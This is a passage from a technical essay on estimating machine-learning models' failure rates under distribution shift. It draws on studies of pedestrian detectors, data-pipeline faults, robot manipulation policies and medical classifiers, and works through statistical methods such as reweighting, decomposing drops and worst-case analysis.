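It also suggests that an engineer can't correct for a camera by adding or subtracting a fixed number of percentage points. Automatic exposure did better than the average manual setting in these photographs (34.2% against 21.4%), but worse in an earlier set of photographs of pictures on a luminous screen (59.8% against 65.6%). Image brightness also predicted accuracy poorly. In three of the lighting conditions, one network classified 64% to 67% of the images correctly at settings that made them look too dark or too bright to people, but at most 49% at settings chosen for human eyes.

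Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, give some reason to doubt that an engineer could imitate the new camera by editing the old test images. On the luminous pictures, the image classifier CLIP was right 49.0% of the time with automatic exposure and 82.5% when the researchers chose the camera settings for each scene. They also tested seven methods that adapt a classifier to each image, and adding copies with digitally altered brightness and colour lowered the accuracy of all seven. Editing cannot restore detail that an overexposed sensor never captured, although adding blur or noise to a good image may be easier than recovering detail from a bad one. The evidence is indirect because the researchers used the copies to try to improve classification and did not check whether edited images predict a particular camera's failures.

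### What the driving datasets isolate

In the pedestrian studies, predictions were off by 0.5 to 5 points within the Berkeley dataset and by about 10 points on JAAD and Cityscapes. The Berkeley result gives some support to the stability assumption for changes in daylight and group size when the recording and labelling practices stay the same.

The results on the other two datasets cannot be attributed to the camera alone, because the labelling also differed. O'Brien and colleagues identified pedestrians in the road from labelled drivable areas in the Berkeley images, by hand in JAAD, and from an outline of the road surface in Cityscapes. For Cityscapes, they also drew each pedestrian's box around the outermost edges of a labelled silhouette, which could affect whether a detection counts as a match. The streets may also have differed in hidden features such as distance. Image resolution alone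 probably does not explain the results, since both datasets have larger images than Berkeley's but their errors went in opposite directions.

The Cityscapes error is the clearer evidence against stability. The mix of contexts in Cityscapes was nearly certain, because every image shows a city street and the researchers measured the brightness directly. Untested contexts can't explain the error either, because they lower the predicted recall and the prediction for Cityscapes was too high. For pedestrians outside the road, the Berkeley test set was large enough to keep sampling noise small. Most of the 10 points must therefore come from changed failure rates within contexts. By the inequality above, an average change of 10 points means that at least one context changed by 10 points or more.

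The predicted recall on JAAD was too low. Untested contexts and the rough estimate of the scene mix could account for part of the error. O'Brien and colleagues did not identify which physical changes cause such differences, leaving that to future work.

### When the population and the recording both change

Data pipelines can fail in much the same way as cameras, and they are easier to experiment on. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* compares a change in the population with a change in how software records it. In its experiment on music subscribers, the users became less active, a failed database join recorded zero activity for half of them, or both happened. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score over 30 draws.

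| Scenario | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting treats every recorded zero as a truly inactive user, which is wrong after the failed join. Optimal transport instead assumes that the same people have been recorded differently, so it pairs each new record with a labelled old one and carries over the old label. This suits the failed join, but when users really do become less active, the method matches them with formerly active users and gives them outdated labels. When both changes happened at once, assuming no change worked better than either method.

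The same fall in recorded activity can thus call for opposite corrections, and the activity figures alone don't reveal which one is right. The researchers' own method looks for evidence in the pipeline's records and reproduces both changes on the old labelled data:

1. Check the pipeline's logs for changed operations, such as failed joins, outdated snapshots or new calculation rules.
2. Apply the same fault to the labelled data at the same rate, for example by deleting 60% of the ages and filling the gaps as the live system does.
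3. Weight the labelled records to match the new population, using only features or rows that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered records and calculate its weighted performance.

They tested the method on twelve public datasets and on separate data about subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. When the twelve datasets had missing values, its F1 estimates were off by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.040 for importance weighting, 0.122 for optimal transport and 0.048 for assuming no change. The error rose to 0.038 when the method reproduced only the population change and to 0.040 when it reproduced only the fault, so both parts improved the estimates.

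The gain was much larger where the fault dominated. For taxi trips with altered feature calculations, importance weighting misjudged the model's average error by 0.128, hardly better than the 0.131 from assuming no change. The combined method was off by 0.014. On the loan data with missing values, however, assuming no change gave the best F1 estimate, with an error of 0.029 against 0.034.

These experiments favoured the method because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main tests, specified exactly which ones were present. When they introduced four faults at once and identified only some, the error grew with the number left out. In a simulated twelve weeks of monitoring, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The fall also occurred without the introduced faults, and the researchers did not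 establish its cause. Step 3 still requires the stability assumption for the features used as weights, so the method would miss a hidden change in why people cancel.

All the data are tabular, so the lesson applies to cameras only by analogy. An engineer could simulate the new lens's effects on the old test images and then reweight the images by clock time and weather records, which do not depend on the lens. But no record covers everything a lens does to an image, whereas a log entry records the fault in a failed join exactly.

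### Dividing up a drop in performance

Once some labels from the new domain exist, an engineer can measure how much of a performance drop comes from a changed mix of inputs and how much from changed failure rates. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, make this comparison on a shared mix of inputs, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both domains. Their method also works with recorded features, so for contexts the shared mix is

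s(c) = p_T(c) p_O(c) / [p_T(c) + p_O(c)] × constant

and the rise in the failure rate is the sum of three parts:

1. Σ [s(c) − p_T(c)] g_T(c), the move from the test mix to the shared mix, at the old failure rates
2. Σ s(c) [g_O(c) − g_T(c)], the change in failure rates on the shared mix
3. Σ [p_O(c) − s(c)] g_O(c), the move from the shared mix to the operating mix, at the new failure rates

If *c* is the network's whole input instead of a context, a fixed network's failure rate for a given *c* can change only if the relation between inputs and labels changes, so the second part measures only that change. With contexts, the second part also includes the effects of hidden features and new cameras.

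In the city where wet nights raised the night-time failure rate from 40% to 50%, the share of night driving rises from 20% in the test set to 70% in operation, and the overall failure rate rises from 16% to 38%. The shared mix is 58% day and 42% night, and the three parts of the increase are 6.49, 4.16 and 11.35 points. The second part is smaller than the 7-point error of the reweighted prediction because the shared mix contains less night driving than the new city does. The remaining 2.84 points of that error are in the third part, so a small second part does not prove that reweighting would have worked.

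*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simpler split that compares the failure rates on the operating mix. In this example, it attributes 15 points to the changed mix and 7 to the changed rates, and those 7 points are the error that matters for reweighting. This split requires knowing the old failure rate for everything that occurs in operation. Cai and colleagues chose the shared mix to avoid comparing rates where one domain has hardly any examples.

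Cai and colleagues trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict who had a job, leaving out education to create a hidden feature. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The change in how the recorded features relate to employment accounted for 6.29 points of the drop, with a standard error of about 1 point. The two changes in the mix accounted for 0.78 and 1.35 points. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland.

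Cai and colleagues compared satellite images from before 2013 with images from 2016 onwards, using the network's embeddings in place of contexts. A standard network lost 7.4 points of accuracy, and almost none of the loss (−0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.40) came from a change in the relation between embeddings and labels. For a second network, trained to make embeddings from the two periods look alike, that change accounted for 5.29 of the roughly 7 points lost. The images were the same, so whether failure rates stay stable depends on the network as well as the domain, and evidence of stability for one network does not carry over to its replacement.

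An average change near zero can also hide changes that cancel, such as when a network gets 10 points worse at night and 10 points better during the day. Singh and colleagues therefore test subgroups. The user chooses a minimum group size and a tolerance, and the test checks whether the expected loss, with the inputs held fixed, has risen by more than the tolerance in any group of at least that size. A second stage looks for a few variables that could explain the rise. Applied to contexts, this method directly tests the stability assumption, and it needs labels from both domains.

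Small samples often miss a real rise, however, so a test that finds none does not prove stability. With 200 night-time tests in each domain, an ordinary significance test would detect a rise from 40% to 45% only about one time in six. For a safety claim, the engineer should show that the largest rise compatible with the data is below *d*. If both measured rates are 40%, ruling out a rise of 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 520 tests in each domain.

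### Guessing the hidden change from the visible one

An engineer without labels cannot safely assume that domains with similar recorded features are also similar in hidden ones. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested this assumption with 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments. They predicted each site's result from every other site's, adjusting for recorded features such as age, gender and education. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the target site's result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals with no adjustment.

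The size of the visible change was still informative. Jin and colleagues measured how far the average recorded features had moved, in standard deviations, and put the unexplained change in the result on a similar scale. The unexplained change was usually the smaller of the two. A rough limit on the average change in failure rates would therefore be

shift in the recorded features × standard deviation of the outcomes within contexts

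For the day and night detector, the standard deviation of outcomes within contexts is about 0.35. If the share of night driving rises from 20% to 24%, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the limit is 3.5 points. If it rises to 70%, the limit is 43 points, too large to be useful.

These experiments also suited the rule, because the sites followed the same protocol and differed in many small, accidental ways. Jin and colleagues warn against applying it when, for example, one site recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people. Moving a detector to a new city with a new camera is a similarly deliberate change. Their results come from experiments on people, so anyone using the rule for detectors would first need to check it on detectors.

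### Tests that would settle the matter

The most direct check for a given network is to treat cities that already have labels as if they were new. The engineer measures the failure rate per context in the main test set and in each held-out city, then records the largest change. Comparing only the overall failure rates could hide changes that cancel out across contexts. The held-out cities must also be excluded from the network's training data, or its failure rates will look more stable than they are.

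If the new city is like a random draw from the same group as *k* held-out cities, and the samples are of similar size, the chance that its change exceeds the largest change among those cities is at most 1/(*k* + 1). This limit is 5% with 19 held-out cities. With two outside datasets, as in the pedestrian study, it is one in three, however many images they contain.

If the engineer uses the same camera in every city, hidden features of the streets are the most likely cause of any change in performance. To measure the effect of a new camera, the engineer can mount it beside the old one and drive both through familiar streets. Both cameras then record each pedestrian in the same street, in the same light and at the same distance, as in Baek and colleagues' photographs.

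This paired test also needs fewer labels. Suppose that, of 1,000 pedestrians, the detector finds 60 only with the old camera and 30 only with the new one. Recall has fallen by 3 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. With two separate samples of 1,000 pedestrians and a recall of 70%, the standard error would be about 2 points, too large to distinguish a 3-point fall from chance. A new camera can raise or lower recall depending on the scene, so the drive should include every context that matters, especially night if the car will mostly drive in the dark.

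## Whether the new domain can be described and the test set covers it

Even if the failure rate in each context carries over to a new city, the prediction can be wrong because the engineer misjudged how common each context will be there, or ran too few tests in the contexts that will matter most. Both problems are easier to check for than a changed failure rate. The engineer can estimate the mix of contexts without knowing what mistakes the network makes, and can count the tests in each context before predicting anything.

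### Where the frequencies come from

Public records are the cheapest source of data on how often a condition occurs. O'Brien and colleagues give the chance of snow in Boston as an example of a frequency known without annotated data. But weather records count hours or days, while predicting recall requires the share of pedestrians who appear in each condition. Suppose a car spends 70% of its driving hours at night but passes three times as many pedestrians per hour by day. Then 44% of the pedestrians appear at night. A detector that misses 10% of pedestrians by day and 40% at night will miss 23% overall, compared with the 31% calculated from driving hours.

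If there are no records, an engineer can annotate a small sample from the new domain, as O'Brien and colleagues did for the scene types in JAAD. A random sample of 100 independent images estimates a share of 70% to within about 9 points. In the day and night example, the two failure rates differ by 30 points, so an error of 9 points in the share of night driving changes the predicted failure rate by only 2.7 points. Labelling 100 pedestrians and counting the misses gives a margin of about 9 points on the failure rate itself. Annotating contexts therefore gives a more precise estimate for the same sample size, provided the failure rates within them are stable.

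The JAAD sample has the same weakness as the weather records because it counts images rather than pedestrians. City streets probably have more pedestrians per image than residential streets, so the share of images taken on city streets would understate the share of pedestrians who are on those streets.

Automatic tagging can cover many more images, but its mistakes distort the frequencies. Imagine a program that flags 90% of night images correctly and also flags 5% of daytime images by mistake. If 70% of the operating images show night, it flags 64.5% of them. An engineer who knows the two error rates can recover the true share:

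(64.5% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 70%

This correction is easy to get wrong because the percentages of flagged and unflagged images that really show night change with the mix of day and night images, even when the tagging program is as accurate as before. In a test set with 20% night images, for example, 82% of the flagged images and 2.6% of the unflagged ones show night. Applying those percentages to the operating images gives a night share of 54% and a predicted failure rate of 26% instead of 31%. This is why Chen and colleagues need separate error rates for each domain in *Mandoline*. Their method also lets a tagging program abstain on images it cannot classify.

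### The cost of multiplying separate frequencies

Records often give the frequency of each feature but not of their combinations. Suppose a detector fails in 60% of cases in rain at night and in 10% of all other cases. In the new city, it rains 30% of the time and is dark 50% of the time. If rain and darkness are independent, it is both rainy and dark 15% of the time, and the predicted failure rate is 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 10% = 17.5%. If rain falls only at night, it is both rainy and dark 30% of the time, and the rate is 25%. If rain falls only by day, the rate is 10%. The separate frequencies are the same in all three scenarios, so they can only narrow the predicted failure rate to between 10% and 25%.

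For two yes-or-no features, the error from assuming independence is the product of two quantities:

(true share of rainy nights − product of the separate shares) × (g_both − g_rain − g_night + g_neither)

*g_both* is the failure rate in rain at night, *g_rain* the rate in rain by day, *g_night* the rate on dry nights and *g_neither* the rate on dry days. If rain falls only at night, the true failure rate in the example is 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 points above the prediction.

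The second factor measures how far the combined effect of rain and darkness departs from the sum of their separate effects. An engineer can estimate it from the old test results. If it is close to zero, multiplying the separate frequencies introduces little error, however strongly rain and darkness are linked. In the earlier example, rain added 20 points to the failure rate both by day and by night, so an engineer needs only the separate frequencies. Liao and colleagues found that the effects of changing a robot's camera and table height roughly added up, so multiplying would probably have been safe in that case.

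O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the frequencies of brightness and scene type for JAAD, which gives the correct joint frequencies only if the two are independent. They could have roughly checked this, because they knew the brightness of each of the 100 images whose scene type they had labelled.

### A probabilistic operational design domain

The list of conditions in an operational design domain usually does not include their frequencies. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, September 2026) adds them. The method extends an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties. The main example is a driverless train, with weather, track, signals, road crossings, stations and forests.

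The engineer builds the model in these steps:

1. Divide each property into classes, such as "snow", "rain" and "dry".
2. Give each property its own frequencies, taken for example from a weather service or a railway institute.
3. Draw an arrow between properties that depend on each other, and describe the dependence with a rule ("no snow when it is warm") or a curve (temperature over the course of a day).
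4. Let an algorithm find the joint distribution that follows these descriptions as closely as possible while keeping every separate frequency unchanged.
5. Add noise where the dependence is loose.

This spares the engineer from filling in a table of conditional probabilities for every combination, which quickly becomes unmanageable. The result is a Bayesian network, a model that factors a joint distribution into smaller conditional ones. The engineer can use it to calculate how common each context is or draw random test cases.

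A parameter β controls the noise. The algorithm starts with a grid that favours matching classes, in which a mismatch of *d* classes gets a weight of exp(−β*d*²). It then rescales the rows and columns until the separate frequencies are correct again. If the engineer states that rain tends to go with night, the earlier example gives these results:

| β | Share of rainy nights | Predicted failure rate |
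|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 15% | 17.5% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 18% |
| 1 | 24% | 22% |
| No noise | 30% | 25% |

The model makes the assumption about dependence explicit, but the engineer still has to find the right β. Wiesbrock suggests checking such parameters with correlation tests, which require data that record both properties together. Such data are easy to get for rain and darkness, because weather stations log rain by the hour, but much harder to get for rain and pedestrians in the road.

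Wiesbrock also proposes a rule for how finely to divide the conditions, called the uniformity hypothesis. The engineer should keep dividing until every case within a class is about equally likely to fail. If this were achieved, a change in the mix of a hidden feature, such as distance, within a class would no longer change that class's failure rate. Wiesbrock concedes that it is hardly possible to find such a division systematically and recommends making the division as fine as possible. But each further division leaves fewer tests per class.

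An engineer can also use the model to reweight existing test results. This requires test data for every class with a non-negligible probability, and Wiesbrock warns that the statistical significance of the results has to be recalculated. A research project used test cases from a rough version of the model as prototypes for testing a railway object detection system, but there has not yet been a thorough trial on a concrete AI system. There is therefore no measured prediction error to compare with the 10 points that O'Brien and colleagues found on JAAD and Cityscapes.

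### How many factors a robot faces

Weather and light are unusually well documented. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts the changes that a robot arm may encounter into 22 axes, most of which contain several factors. The changes include table colour, camera position, clutter, work surface height, object size and shape, and the wording of the instruction. Two of the axes cover properties that the robot's images do not show, such as an object's mass or a surface's friction. Unlike weather and light, the amount of clutter in kitchens and the friction of their plates are not publicly recorded.

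Twenty-two axes with only two values each would define about 4.2 million contexts. Even this many axes may not be enough, because Gao and colleagues derived the list from problems that researchers have already reported, and they expect others to add to it.

Their own benchmark shows how little of this space real trials can cover. They tested three policies on four basic tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and on 55 variations that together covered 13 of the 22 axes. They ran each policy five times per condition, for a total of 885 trials. If a policy succeeds in three trials out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. Each variation changed only one thing, so the results do not show how a policy performs when, for example, the table is higher and the camera has also moved.

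Results on one axis also poorly predict results on many of the others. Gao and colleagues measured how policies' performance on one axis correlated with their performance on another. The average correlation was 0.84 between visual axes, but −0.07 between axes concerned only with the instruction's meaning and 0.02 between axes of different categories. These correlations are rough because they come from a small number of policies, but they give an engineer no reason to assume that good results with a new table colour will carry over to reworded instructions.

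### The worst case when the mix is unknown

An engineer who cannot estimate the mix of contexts can calculate a worst case instead. If any mix of the tested contexts is possible, the worst case is the highest failure rate in any one of them, which is 40% for the day and night detector. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) presents a less extreme version. The user chooses a share *r* of the test set, and the method finds the subset of that size with the highest expected failure rate. In that subset, no kind of case can be more than 1/*r* times as common as in the full test set.

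For *r* = 50%, the worst half of the 1,000 day and night tests contains all 200 night tests and 300 of the day tests. Its failure rate is (80 + 30) ÷ 500 = 22%. If contexts can become up to 3.5 times as common, the worst-case failure rate is 31%, the same as the reweighted prediction for 70% night driving. If the limit is five times or more, the worst case is driving only at night, with a failure rate of 40%.

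The user can also fix the known frequencies and let only the others vary. In the earlier example, the detector missed 60% of pedestrians on wet nights, 40% on dry nights, 30% on wet days and 10% on dry days. The worst half of those 1,000 tests is entirely dark and has a miss rate of 56%. If the engineer knows that half the driving will be in the dark, as in the test set, only the weather can vary. The worst-case miss rate then falls to 39%, with rain on every night and on 40% of the days.

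Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They tested how the model would perform if doctors ordered a laboratory test more or less often, with the patients' demographics and the frequency of sepsis held fixed. The evaluation data came from 10,000 emergency patients at one hospital, where doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital. The worst subset with the second hospital's ordering rate contained 39% of the evaluation patients, and the model's accuracy on it was close to its real accuracy at the second hospital.

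This was a favourable check, because the two hospitals belong to the same network and have similar patients. The researchers also used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the size of the subset, so they already knew something about the new mix. The analysis still helped find the conditions in which the model does badly. In the smaller worst-case subsets, being tested was less closely linked to having sepsis, which suggests that the model would do worse in hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively.

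The worst case covers only situations that occur in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of emergency department data, which cannot show how a model would perform in an intensive care unit, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department. The method also relies on the stability assumption that failure rates stay the same for a given combination of the fixed and varying features.

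Small samples can distort the worst case in either direction. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate expected failure with a fitted model, which may smooth over rare situations with many failures and so make the worst case look too mild. Taking the highest measured rate instead tends to make it look too severe. For example, if a detector's true miss rate for pedestrians is 30% in each of 30 contexts, and each context has 16 tests, the highest measured rate will be about 54% on average.

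Some requirements apply to each group separately, so the mix of groups does not matter. Wiesbrock imagines a train that may fail to detect at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. If it misses 2 in 100 million people with dark skin and 1 in 10 billion with light skin, and both groups are equally common, the average is close to the limit. The system is still unacceptable because it fails the requirement for people with dark skin. Checking each group requires enough tests of that group, but not knowledge of how common it is.

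### How many tests a prediction rests on

Reweighting makes a test set behave like a smaller one. If the tests are independent and the mix of contexts is known, the variance of the predicted failure rate is

variance = Σ p_O(c)² g(c) [1 − g(c)] / N_c

where *N_c* is the number of tests in context *c*. A context contributes a large variance if it is common in operation and rare in the test set. For the day and night detector, the 95% interval around the predicted 31% is about ±5 points.

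The effective sample size summarizes the loss using only the weights *w* of the individual tests:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The 800 daytime tests have a weight of 0.375 and the 200 night tests a weight of 3.5, so the effective size is 1,000² ÷ 2,562.5, or about 390. It would be 1,000 if the new mix matched the test set and 200 if the car drove only at night. This is an approximation because it ignores the failure rates. With those included, the 1,000 old tests give an estimate as precise as about 360 labelled cases drawn at random from the new domain would. This comparison covers only random error, and the old tests may also be biased.

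An engineer can calculate the effective size before running the network, and so can use it to compare several ways of defining the contexts. Including unnecessary features can greatly reduce the effective size. If the car's bonnet is visible in every operating image but in only 10% of the test images, weighting by the bonnet as well would discard the other 90% and cut the effective size to 39. Chen and colleagues simulated this problem by adding an irrelevant feature that every new example had but few of the old ones did. When the feature was rare enough in the old data, weighting by all the features gave a larger error than the difference between the two domains. *Mandoline*, which left out the irrelevant feature, had a relative error of 0.01.

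The Berkeley test set averaged only 16 tests per context for pedestrians in the road. How much this matters depends on the new domain. This example assumes that the tests are spread evenly across contexts and that the detector misses 30% of pedestrians in each. If the new pedestrians are also spread evenly, all 484 tests count equally and the margin of error is about 4 points. If they all fall in three dark contexts, the prediction depends on 48 tests and the margin is 13 points. If they all fall in one, it is 22 points. The real tests were spread less evenly, since some contexts had none.

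The variance formula is also unreliable in the contexts with the fewest tests. If the detector found all three pedestrians tested in a context, the measured miss rate is 0% and that context adds nothing to the variance, although three successes are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 63%. O'Brien and colleagues published their predictions without such intervals, and O'Brien's 2022 doctoral thesis leaves estimating the uncertainty to future work.

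No realistic set of labelled images is large enough to estimate very low failure rates. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100 million to within half its value takes about 1.5 billion test cases, by one of Wiesbrock's formulas. Wiesbrock therefore recommends combining the method with simulated tests, which again raises the question of whether the simulator causes the same failures as reality.

### What to assume about untested contexts

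If a context has no tests, its failure rate is unknown. Let *u* be the share of the operating domain in untested contexts. As with the embedding map's unknown images, the true failure rate then lies between two limits, apart from the other errors:

Σ p_O(c) g(c) over tested contexts ≤ failure rate ≤ the same sum + u

O'Brien and colleagues assigned untested contexts the maximum loss, which means reporting the upper limit. Whether this is useful depends on *u* and on the requirement. Suppose the specification allows a failure rate of 35%, and the detector fails in 20% of cases in the tested contexts. If 10% of the operating domain is untested, the overall failure rate is between 18% and 28%, so the detector passes even on the worst assumption. If 40% is untested, the rate is between 12% and 52%, and the tests do not show whether the detector is safe. Reporting only the 52% would make it look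 as if they had shown the detector to be unsafe.

The upper limit is also conservative only about the untested share. It does not account for a rise in failure rates in the tested contexts or for an underestimate of *u*. O'Brien and colleagues used this rule on Cityscapes and still overpredicted recall by about 10 points.

The rule can mislead an engineer who is comparing cities. One city may get a higher predicted failure rate than another only because more of its contexts are untested. The engineer would do better to compare the two ranges and, if they overlap, collect tests for the missing contexts.

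The estimated miss rate for a context also changes abruptly, from 100% with no tests to 0% after a single detected pedestrian. An engineer could avoid this jump by using an upper confidence limit for each context. With no misses, the 95% limit falls from 100% with no tests to 95% with one, 63% with three and 17% with 16. Adding up these limits over 30 contexts gives a very pessimistic total, because the contexts are unlikely to all be near their limits at once. The limits still identify the contexts where more tests would help most.

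### Melanomas that the test set did not contain

A context can contain many tests and still lack the cases that matter. In the 2022 thesis, O'Brien examined a network trained on part of the HAM10000 dataset to classify photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or benign. On separate test images from the same dataset, its AUC was 0.852. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On SIIM-ISIC, a dataset collected at six centres over 22 years, the AUC was 0.599.

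O'Brien applied the feature ranking from the pedestrian study to the patient's age and sex, the lesion's location, and the image's average hue, saturation and brightness. Saturation, the vividness of the colours, ranked first. The flaw in the score's overlap penalty cannot explain this result, because the penalty does not apply to the first feature selected. Saturation has no clinical meaning, so O'Brien concluded that the network had not learned to tell melanomas from benign lesions in a meaningful way.

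This may have happened because the melanoma images had saturations between 0% and 38%, while the benign ones ranged from 0% to 70%. A network could therefore do well on vivid images by calling them all benign. Above 40% saturation, the test set can be used to measure how often the network recognizes a benign lesion, but not how often it finds a melanoma. A table of overall accuracy by saturation would hide this gap, because the rows above 40% would contain many tests and perhaps very few errors. To predict recall, an engineer has to count the melanomas, rather than all the images, in each context.

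The results by subgroup could be misleading for the same reason. O'Brien divided the test images at 25% saturation and by the patient's age and sex. The AUC was at least 0.93 in every high-saturation group and at most 0.74 in every low-saturation one. But all the melanomas in the high-saturation groups lay between 25% and 38% saturation, while the benign images extended to 70%, so a network could have done well in those groups simply by giving duller images a higher melanoma score. The higher AUC therefore may not mean that vivid images are easier to classify.

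The lack of vivid melanomas in the test set explains only part of the poor result on SIIM-ISIC. The network also recognized benign lesions much less reliably there, including at low saturations, where HAM10000 had examples of both classes. More vivid melanomas in the test set would not have helped predict that drop, because the failure rate changed within contexts the test set already covered.
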